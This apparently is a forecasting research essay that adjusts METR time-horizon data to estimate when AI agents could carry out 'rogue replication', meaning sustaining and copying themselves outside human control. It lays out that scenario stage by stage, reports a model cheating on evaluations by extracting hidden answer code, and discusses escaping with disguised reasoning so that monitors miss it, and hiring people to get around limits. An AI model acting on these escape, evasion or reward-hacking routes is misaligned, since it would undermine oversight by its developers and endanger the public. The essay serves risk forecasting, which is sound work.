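*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate such as 50% is the wrong standard for human-level ability, because people also fail at long tasks. By its reading of METR's data, human baseliners succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, and extending their success curve gives about 3% for tasks of one work month. An agent that completed 10% of month-long tasks would fall far short of the 50% standard but succeed about three times as often as people. The post therefore measures the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross.

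If skilled groups rarely succeed at projects like those in the scenario, it makes little sense for a catastrophe forecast to require that agents succeed 90% of the time.

The crossing point is a poor measure, however, because small changes in either curve can move it enormously. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's log odds of success fall by 0.58 per doubling of task length and the baseliners' by 0.38, and the curves cross at 440 minutes. Opus 4.5's log odds fall by 0.40, and its curve crosses the baseliners' at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally. When it assumes instead that properly motivated people would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point falls to 36 minutes.

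The post's projected dates are much less sensitive. In its fitted trend, agents overtake the measured baseliners at every task length in September 2026. If people's true success rate on 16-hour tasks were 80%, the date would be April 2027. The date changes so little because the post assumes a very steep curve, in which the crossing point reaches infinity on a definite date. The post says the statistical support for this shape changes with the choice of models.

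Another difficulty is that the human curve combines many people. Ord noticed that baseliners had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours, when a constant hazard would have put them below 1% by then. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he gets it by halving the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) One possible explanation is that people recover from mistakes better than agents do. But Ord adds that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same flat curve even if each had a constant hazard, much as Zhao's mixture of tasks does. The combined curve may therefore not describe any individual, and a scenario is more likely to resemble the work of a capable person or team than that of an average contractor.

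Records of real attempts are a better source of human success rates than METR's baseliners. For the first stage of rogue replication, a forecaster could look up the share of new freelancers who cover their costs within a year. If that share is one in ten, agents with a similar success rate could still complete the stage, provided they can make about ten separate attempts.

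## Adjusting for messy work

The dates so far assume that the scenario's work is as tidy as METR's test tasks, which have clear instructions, automatic scoring and an environment that mostly changes only when the agent acts. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economic work. An agent trying to sustain itself outside human control would have to deal with a changing world and people trying to stop it, and often couldn't quickly tell whether its plan was working.

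### What METR counts as messiness

Kwa and colleagues (2025) listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder than test tasks and that they expected to affect agents. The table groups the features by type.

| Type | Messiness factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; the task needs real-time coordination; opponents exploit weak play | A rival program attacks any flaw in the agent's code |
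| Cost of mistakes | A key resource is limited; the agent can't easily start again; irreversible mistakes are likely | The agent gets only a few guesses, and wrong ones count against it |
| Feedback and scoring | The agent has no ready way to check its work; causes are hard to tell apart; the scoring rules are partly hidden; some requirements are unstated; scoring isn't purely automatic | A computer system slows down at random, so the agent can't tell whether its last change was to blame |
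| Unfamiliarity | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the agent has to gather new information; the situation is novel | The agent has to work out how an unknown system behaves by probing it |
| Changes to itself | The agent has to modify its own code or tools; it has to improve its general abilities | The agent writes training data that makes it better at many tasks |

Each factor is a yes-or-no question. For example, a task counts as having likely irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. Two contractors and a researcher rated METR's longer tasks (those from HCAST and RE-Bench). Each task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

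METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results therefore provide little direct evidence about very messy work.

### What the 2025 results showed

Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every test of a guess was costly.

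But agents improved at about the same pace on tidy and messy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and messier halves. Kwa and colleagues also found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, though even those were tidy compared with most real projects.

The 8.1-point penalty is probably too high for today's agents. METR chose the factors partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time, and Kwa and colleagues warn that adjustments based on them may work less well for much later models. The blog post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested other features of METR's tasks and found only small effects with wide error ranges. One of the three most promising features had the opposite effect to the one expected.

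A task can also become messier for people without becoming harder for agents. In a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less guidance on where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%, because the original instructions had often led it to search for a report title that didn't quite match the one in the file. A forecaster therefore needs to consider how a messy feature affects agents as well as people.

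### When people check the work

Automatic scoring can miss faults that a person would notice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests, which the agent could not see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, and all 15 needed substantial extra work before they could be added to the project.

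Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests missed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers spent on a typical issue.

An agent that fails all 15 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 18%. With the slope of 0.6 from METR's software tasks, a fall from 38% to 18% is equivalent to lengthening the tasks by 1.7 doublings. The true penalty for this agent could be much larger, but the sample is small, the agent's software was basic, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

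The penalty also depends on who has to accept the work. An agent maintaining its own copies doesn't need to write documentation that would satisfy an open-source maintainer, so most of the faults METR found would not stop it. Paying customers would be more like reviewers, though many would be less strict. When maintainers graded agents' fixes to METR's own repository by hand, the agents still succeeded at roughly the rates predicted from the contractors' times, so human review may not always lower success rates much.

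Automatic scoring has become less reliable as agents have got better at exploiting it. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that passes a test this way may be unable to do the same work in the real world, where there is no hidden answer. If METR misses some of the cheating, its time-horizon estimates will be too long.

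METR's developer trial shows how far test results and practical usefulness could diverge in early 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools while experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Many of the tasks took about an hour, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at the time. METR suspected that part of the explanation was that the AI wrote code that worked but needed cleaning up.

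That result is now mainly of historical interest. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot compares two models on a task with a clear numerical goal, so it can't show whether the trial's slowdown has reversed or how well agents handle messy work. Both studies also measure how much AI helps people, but a catastrophe forecast depends on what agents can do on their own.

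### The judgment tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update included tasks with no simple right answer. In one, agents designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The second task is probably based on a set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

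Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements can both be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being something researchers would want to use.

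The headline on that account is mainly about models lagging on judgment, while Kinniment and colleagues titled their own report to say that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. These can both be right, because agents are worse at judgment than at work a program can check, but have improved at it over the past year. The ratings don't show whether agents' judgment is improving as fast as their performance on tidy tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

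### A fixed penalty or a slower trend

There are two simple ways to include messiness in a forecast. With a fixed penalty, agents' horizon on messy work is always the same number of times shorter than on tidy work. If the penalty is $k$ doublings and the doubling time is $D$, then

$$\text{delay} = D \times k$$

whatever the required horizon. With a slower trend, the horizon on messy work has a longer doubling time $D'$, so the delay grows with the number of doublings still needed:

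$$\text{delay} = (D' - D) \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The table gives the delay for a current horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months on tidy tasks.

| Assumption about messy work | Delay for a 160-hour stage | Delay for a 1,280-hour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of three doublings | 11 months | 11 months |
| Doubling every 7 months, no penalty today | 7 months | 17 months |
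| Doubling every 7 months and a penalty of three doublings | 28 months | 38 months |

The second row is the least realistic, because if agents have been improving more slowly on messy work for some time, they should already be behind on it. A forecaster who expects a slower trend should usually include a penalty as well.

A slower trend, like any error in the doubling time, matters most for distant scenarios. In Kwa and colleagues' example, which has eight doublings to go, halving the horizon delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

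The best direct evidence for a fixed penalty is that scores rose by an equal 40 points on tidier and messier tasks. The improvement in evaluation design is at least compatible with a fixed penalty. However, the 40-point comparison ends in May 2025, and AI companies have since relied heavily on training with automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. If they haven't, the 3.6-month doubling time may apply only to tidy work.

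The strongest case for a slower trend comes from data on real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months, but messiness may not account for all of it. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was only about 12 minutes. If that is how long OpenAI's own staff would need, newcomers would probably need much longer. On similarly short jobs, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing 33 by those ratios leaves a factor of 1.8 to 6.6, or 0.9 to 2.7 doublings. Four months of growth is also too short a period to establish a trend.

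A fixed penalty is therefore the better central assumption. But the evidence for it is old, so a forecast should also include a slow case in which the horizon on messy work doubles every seven months.

### Scoring rogue replication

Opponents, irreversible errors and slow feedback are likely to matter most for agents that sustain and copy themselves. Of METR's 16 factors, one covers opponents and two cover errors that are hard to undo. None covers slow feedback directly, but two are close to it: having no ready way to check one's work, and being unable to tell what caused a result. The totals below are illustrative counts over all 16.

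| Stage | Opponents | Irreversible errors | Slow or unclear feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money | Few | Few, since the agent can look for another customer | Yes | 7 |
| Obtain computing power | Few | Few | No | 3 |
| Set up working copies | Few | Few | No | 3 |
| Keep the copies running | Only if someone tries to shut them down | Some | Some | 7, or 9 with opponents |
| Change plans | Only if someone tries to shut them down | Yes, since a bad plan can use up the money | Yes | 10, or 11 with opponents |

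Obtaining computing power and setting up copies are about as messy as METR's average task, so they need no adjustment. Changing plans scores about seven points above the average, which the forecaster has to convert into doublings.

The number of doublings in task length that equals one messiness point depends on whether we use the average across models or a single agent. Averaged across models, success on METR's longer tasks falls by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of length, so a messiness point, which lowers success by 8.1 percentage points, equals about one doubling. For a single agent with a slope of 0.6, a fall from 50% to 41.9% equals only about half a doubling. Seven messiness points therefore add between 3.5 and seven doublings. The lower figure seems more plausible for two reasons. METR chose factors that troubled older models, and its longer tasks tend to be messier,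 so its horizons already include some of the penalty.

The comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggests a penalty of 0.9 to 2.7 doublings, and the 2025 code review suggests at least 1.7. Three doublings is a reasonable central estimate for the planning stage, with a low case of one and a high case of seven.

| Penalty for messiness | Date for the 160-hour planning stage at 50% success |
|---|---|
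| None | Mid-July 2027 |
| One doubling | Late October 2027 |
| Three doublings | Early June 2028 |
| Seven doublings | Mid-August 2029 |

If the horizon on messy work doubles every seven months, the three-doubling penalty gives early November 2029.

If the agent can't try again after a failure, the scenario already requires a higher success rate, so the forecaster should leave the irreversible-error factor out of the messiness score to avoid counting it twice. At half a doubling per point, leaving it out brings the date forward by less than two months.

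Opponents are the hardest factor to treat as a fixed penalty, because they can improve too. METR's 2025 suite included five tasks in which agents wrote code to withstand an adversary, but none in which agents dealt with other autonomous agents. Suppose that keeping the copies running against opponents requires a horizon of 640 hours today, and that better defences double this requirement every 12 months. Agents then close the gap at the difference between the two rates of growth:

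$$\text{effective doubling time} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{3.6}-\frac{1}{12}} \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

Agents starting from 40 hours need four doublings, which take about 21 months instead of 14. If the defenders improve as fast as the agents, the gap never closes. The 12-month figure is invented, but a forecaster who expects defenders to try hard to shut the copies down needs some estimate of how fast defences will improve.

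## Adjusting for work outside software

METR measures time horizons almost entirely on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. An agent that sustains and copies itself would also have to fill in web forms, deal with customers and perhaps get someone to plug in a machine. A forecaster can adjust for this with a domain factor, the ratio of an agent's horizon in one kind of work to its horizon in software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the domain factor can be the largest correction in the forecast.

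### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for several other kinds of work. It relied almost entirely on existing results, using benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and some indication of how long the tasks take people.

Many of the human times were rough. For MATH, a set of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa estimated 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on experience with similar problems while preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, then increased them to account for people's failures. People succeed at about 72% of the tasks, so a two-minute task counts as 2.8 minutes. METR doesn't make this adjustment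 for its own suite.

If METR had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it could fit both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. But most public scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which can't determine two numbers. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon $h$ at which the formula predicts the agent's actual score:

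$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(0.6\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)\big)=\text{overall score}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $t_i$ is the human time for task $i$. METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, and made progress there look too fast. It is also unreliable when an agent's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

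METR left out the video benchmark Video-MME because task length barely predicts success on it. METR kept GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but dropped a few individual results because the strongest models' success no longer depended on task length.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
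| Mathematics contests | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |

Mathematics was close to software, with a doubling time of about three months on Mock AIME. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar pace. Poor mouse control is one possible reason for the gap, since OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined. That may not explain the results on WebArena, where agents did badly even though they could read a web page's underlying structure.

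Driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR based this estimate on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, counting an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. The data come from drivers who choose when to use the software. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but it had no suitable data on Waymo. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

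METR acknowledges that the study has a selection problem. Companies can readily train on benchmark tasks because they are easy to run and score, and researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate.

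### Computer use since then

The levels in the table are well out of date. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) introduced a harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading receipts, checking a bank account and an inbox, and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the original short tasks.

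METR's shortcut can turn both scores into rough horizons if we assume every task has the median length. A score of 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, and a score of 83.5% on 112-second tasks (the original's median) implies about 12 minutes. The two horizons are similar even though the benchmarks have very different task lengths, which is encouraging for the method.

In the spring of 2025, the best score on OSWorld was 42.5%, which implies a horizon of about 80 seconds. The horizon grew to between 12 and 20 minutes in a little over a year, doubling about every four months, which is close to the pace in software. The ratio between the software and computer-use horizons has therefore barely changed. In spring 2025, METR's estimate of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 was about 70 times the computer-use horizon. In mid-2026, its estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview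 was between 50 and 80 times the computer-use horizon. The later comparison is rough because it uses two different models and METR's figure for Mythos Preview was a minimum.

I would therefore keep the range of 40 to 100 for work that an agent has to do through a screen, though the reason for the gap seems to have changed. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* clicked accurately enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. A factor based on this benchmark already includes much of the effect of messiness, so a forecaster who uses one shouldn't add the full messiness penalty as well.

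Epoch AI published an index of progress in mathematics in April 2026, rather than a time horizon. On that index, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on that setting, although the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. Progress may therefore differ in speed even between types of programming task.

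### The missing ten-minute AGI

In *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if AI could do hour-long tasks. It gave three main reasons.

One was that horizons depend heavily on the domain. A similar analysis of chess would give computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and today's chess programs horizons of decades. Another was that many real tasks need success rates of 95% or more. The last was that real tasks depend on context. To answer an email about a job, an AI needs to know whether the recipient wants the job, when they are free, and perhaps what the sender and recipient said to each other last week.

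Epoch AI also predicted that OSWorld scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025. This seems to have happened about half a year late. *OSWorld 2.0* still cited 83.5% as the leading example in June 2026, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 at 86% and a more specialised agent at 90.2% on 1 August 2026.

The broader argument has held up better. Agents nearly mastered the short OSWorld tasks, yet completed only a fifth of the longer, more connected ones. In November, when software horizons were around a work week, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI's earlier advice to pay more attention to the doubling time than to the level also looks right, because computer use kept pace with software without closing the gap.

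The argument about context applies less to rogue replication than to office work. An agent running its own small business would have its own inbox and schedule, and it wouldn't need to guess an employer's preferences. It would still have to keep track of everything over weeks, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had trouble keeping track of things.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more horizon estimates than any other domain near software, though they differ on how long the horizon is. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate that gave the best models a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. In that estimate, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, each model had only one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

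The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a later study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The study estimated time horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Combining the levels from the two studies would imply that horizons doubled almost five times in about eight months, over three times as fast as either study's own trend. Most of that jump must come from differences in tasks and human times. A forecaster should therefore check that the tasks are comparable before calculating a growth rate from levels in different studies. The same concern applies, to some extent, to my own estimate for computer use.

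AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons at 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

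Two models have time horizons for both cyber and software tasks. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks, which converts to about 80 minutes at 50% success with the usual slope. METR's software figures for the same model were 122 and 164 minutes, so the domain factor is between 1.5 and 2. Opus 4.6 has a cyber horizon of three hours and a METR horizon of 12 hours, which gives a factor of four. Both cyber studies limited how much text a model could process per task, so the true factors are probably smaller.

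AISI's suite has also become too easy. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the limit on text, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the newest models. Treating cybersecurity as one doubling behind software is a reasonable default, and it delays the estimated date by less than four months on the current trend.

### Biology, persuasion and physical work

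Task lengths are harder to estimate for laboratory biology. In its 2025 study, METR listed ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, among the tests of dangerous abilities that still needed human completion times before a horizon could be estimated. Even with those times, a horizon for answering questions about laboratory procedures would be little guide to handling samples, so a forecaster would need separate estimates for the two.

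None of the studies above covers persuasion, and I doubt that working time is the right measure for it. How long a skilled person needs to persuade someone depends mostly on the target. A persuader who spends ten hours on a stubborn target hasn't necessarily done anything more complex than one who succeeds in ten minutes. A better measure would be how often agents and skilled people each succeed when given the same amount of contact with similar targets.

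In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, roughly 60 times shorter than its software horizon. But that estimate covers a single task, and *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) shows that for robots too, a task's duration has little to do with its difficulty. It rates robots on reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new objects and places. Robots unload boxes in real warehouses with over 99% reliability, and a humanoid robot sorted packages for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy. Yet robots averaged only about 52% on a set of household challenges that included turning a key in a lock, and no robot could assemble ordinary flat-pack furniture.

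For physical work, unfamiliarity seems to matter far more than task length. Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or surroundings unless someone has tested it, because most demonstrations use robots trained for the exact setting shown. The forecaster should ask whether a robot already does the job a scenario requires in a comparable place. If none does, it is more honest to estimate the probability that a robot could do the job than to apply a domain factor.

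### Work without written reasoning

Today's agents usually write out their reasoning as they work. A June 2026 study found that the time horizon for tasks models solve without written reasoning doubles every 373 days, compared with every 182 days for agents with full tools. At those rates, four doublings take about four years without written reasoning and two years with full tools, and the ratio between the two horizons doubles roughly every year.

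The slower trend matters for scenarios in which someone reads what the agent writes. An AI trying to sabotage its developer's research or prepare its own escape might have to plan without leaving a readable trace. The slower trend could also matter for work that requires reactions too fast for written reasoning.

Rogue replication mostly doesn't depend on it, because the five stages begin after the agent has left its developer's control, and nobody monitors the agent's reasoning on computers it rents itself. A forecaster who adds escape as a sixth stage should consider using the 373-day doubling time for that stage alone. Even for escape, that doubling time gives a date that is too late if the monitoring is patchy or if the agent can disguise its plans in harmless-looking text.

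### Turning a domain factor into a delay

If horizons in another domain are $f$ times shorter than in software but grow equally fast, they lag software by $\log_2 f$ doublings, the same delay as a fixed messiness penalty of that size.

| Domain factor | Doublings | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 40 | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
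| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

If the other domain has its own doubling time, $D'$, it is easier to calculate the whole wait from today. With a required horizon $R$ and a software horizon $h_0$,

$$\text{wait}=D'\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{f\,R}{h_0}\right)$$

For example, renting the first computers was a 12-hour stage in the illustrative figures for rogue replication. Agents with a 40-hour horizon can already do 12 hours of software work. But if the whole stage has to go through websites built for people, the relevant horizon is the one for computer use. That is currently one hour if it is 40 times shorter than the software horizon, or 24 minutes if it is 100 times shorter.

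| Doubling time for computer use | Date with a factor of 40 | Date with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (catching up with software) | Early September 2027 | Mid-December 2027 |
| 3.6 months (same as software) | Early January 2028 | Late May 2028 |
| 7 months | Early January 2029 | Mid-October 2029 |
| 20 months (as in driving) | Late November 2032 | Early February 2035 |

Using a factor of 100 instead of 40 moves the date by five months if the growth rate is the same. An error in the doubling time can move it by a year or several years.

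If time horizons grow at different rates in software and another domain, the domain factor changes over time, and an old estimate of it soon becomes misleading. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the other domain's doubles every seven, the factor doubles every 7.4 months. At those rates, the factor for computer use would have almost quadrupled between spring 2025 and June 2026. It stayed about the same, so equal growth is the better central assumption for computer use. That may not hold in other domains, as driving shows.

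### The slowest part sets the date

If a scenario requires work in several domains, agents can't carry it out until they can do the work in all of them. An agent that can do the software work still can't finish if it can't pass a required identity check, even if it gained the software skills years earlier. A forecaster should therefore estimate a date for each required stage and use the latest one, because an average would be too early.

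Multiplying each stage's human working time by its domain factor converts it into software hours, which makes the stages comparable. Renting computers through a screen then counts as 480 to 1,200 hours, well above the 160 hours for planning, so a stage that looked trivial would determine when agents could carry out the scenario. With the three-doubling penalty for messiness, planning counts as 1,280 hours and is again the slowest stage, though it is only just above the top of the range for renting computers.

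It is worth checking whether the slow part is necessary before accepting such a result. Many companies that rent out computers also accept typed commands, which are ordinary software work. If only one hour of the stage requires a graphical interface, that hour counts as 40 to 100 software hours. Agents would reach a 50% chance of completing it sometime between now and late April 2027.

An agent may also be able to pay a person to do the part it can't. For each stage, the relevant date is the earlier of the two options, and the scenario has to wait for the latest stage:

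$$\text{scenario date}=\max_{\text{stages}}\ \min(\text{date agents can do it},\ \text{date agents can buy it})$$

This is why weak robotics may do little to delay rogue replication. If a machine needs a new part, a technician can fit it, and the agent only has to find the technician, explain the job, check the result and pay. The agent's time horizon on those tasks is probably shorter than on software tasks, but hiring a technician is far easier than building a repair robot.

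Hiring help works less well if the worker would have to know what the work is for, or if the agent can't judge the work. If a scenario requires rare laboratory skills, few people could do the work, and most of them would refuse or report it if they understood its purpose. The agent also needs money, so the estimated date for any stage it pays others to do can't be earlier than the date when agents can get enough money to pay for it.

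## Extending the trend into the future

All the dates so far assume that time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, whether every 3.6 months or every seven. The rate has changed before, and forecasters disagree about whether it will rise further or fall back.

### Three shapes for the trend

One formula covers the main possibilities. Let $D$ be the length of the next doubling, and suppose each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before it. If the required horizon $R$ is $n$ doublings above the current horizon $h_0$, then

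$$\text{wait} = D\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}) = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}, \qquad n=\log_2\frac{R}{h_0}$$

If $r$ is 1, the doubling time is constant and the wait is $Dn$. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes longer.

The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in early December 2026. The next doubling takes 3.6 months in every row except the last. The 1,280-hour column is for the planning stage of rogue replication and includes the penalty of three doublings for messy work.

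| Shape | Work month (167 hours) | Planning stage (1,280 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 80% as long as the last | Late June 2027 | Early December 2027 | Early January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 90% as long | Early July 2027 | Late February 2028 | Early April 2028 |
| Constant doubling time | Mid-July 2027 | Early June 2028 | Mid-August 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer | Mid-August 2027 | Late February 2029 | Mid-August 2029 |
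| Immediate return to seven months | Mid-February 2028 | Early November 2029 | Late March 2030 |

A gradual change in the doubling time hardly affects the date for a work month, which differs by less than two months between the first and fourth rows. For a work year, the difference is more than 19 months. By the sixth doubling, the doubling time is 1.2 months in the first row and nine months in the fourth. If $r$ differs from 1 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the date moves by about $D\varepsilon\,n(n-1)/2$, so the error grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings left.

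Past measurements give some idea of $r$. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes, which is 9.4 doublings below 40 hours. If the doubling time fell smoothly from seven months to 3.6 over those doublings, each one took about 93% as long as the one before. A ratio of 0.8 would mean that doubling times were shrinking much faster than this. But the same results fit a single drop in the doubling time around 2024 with steady growth since, in which case $r$ is now 1.

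### An agent with no finite horizon

When $r$ is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, $D/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.8$, that time is 18 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in early June 2028. With $r = 0.9$, the date is early December 2029.

An infinite horizon can sensibly describe an agent whose success rate stays above 50% on tasks of every length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is finite on every date, so if such an agent ever arrives, growth must have become faster than exponential at some point before then.

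People often state this argument in terms of an agent that outperforms humans at every task length, which is a weaker condition than having an infinite 50% horizon. If skilled people complete only a few percent of very long tasks, an agent could beat them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The argument also doesn't show when the trend bends, which could be at 100 hours or at 100,000.

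In the March 2026 post about her forecasts, Cotra gives a reason it might happen fairly soon. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging between them, but they can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split projects that take years. Long projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

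Cotra thinks that dividing a long project among workers who don't understand the whole probably won't fully work, because everyone on a project benefits from that understanding. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. This is a reason to be suspicious of any catastrophe forecast that assumes agents need a time horizon of years.

### AI speeding up AI research

A more immediate reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held around fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on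 benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

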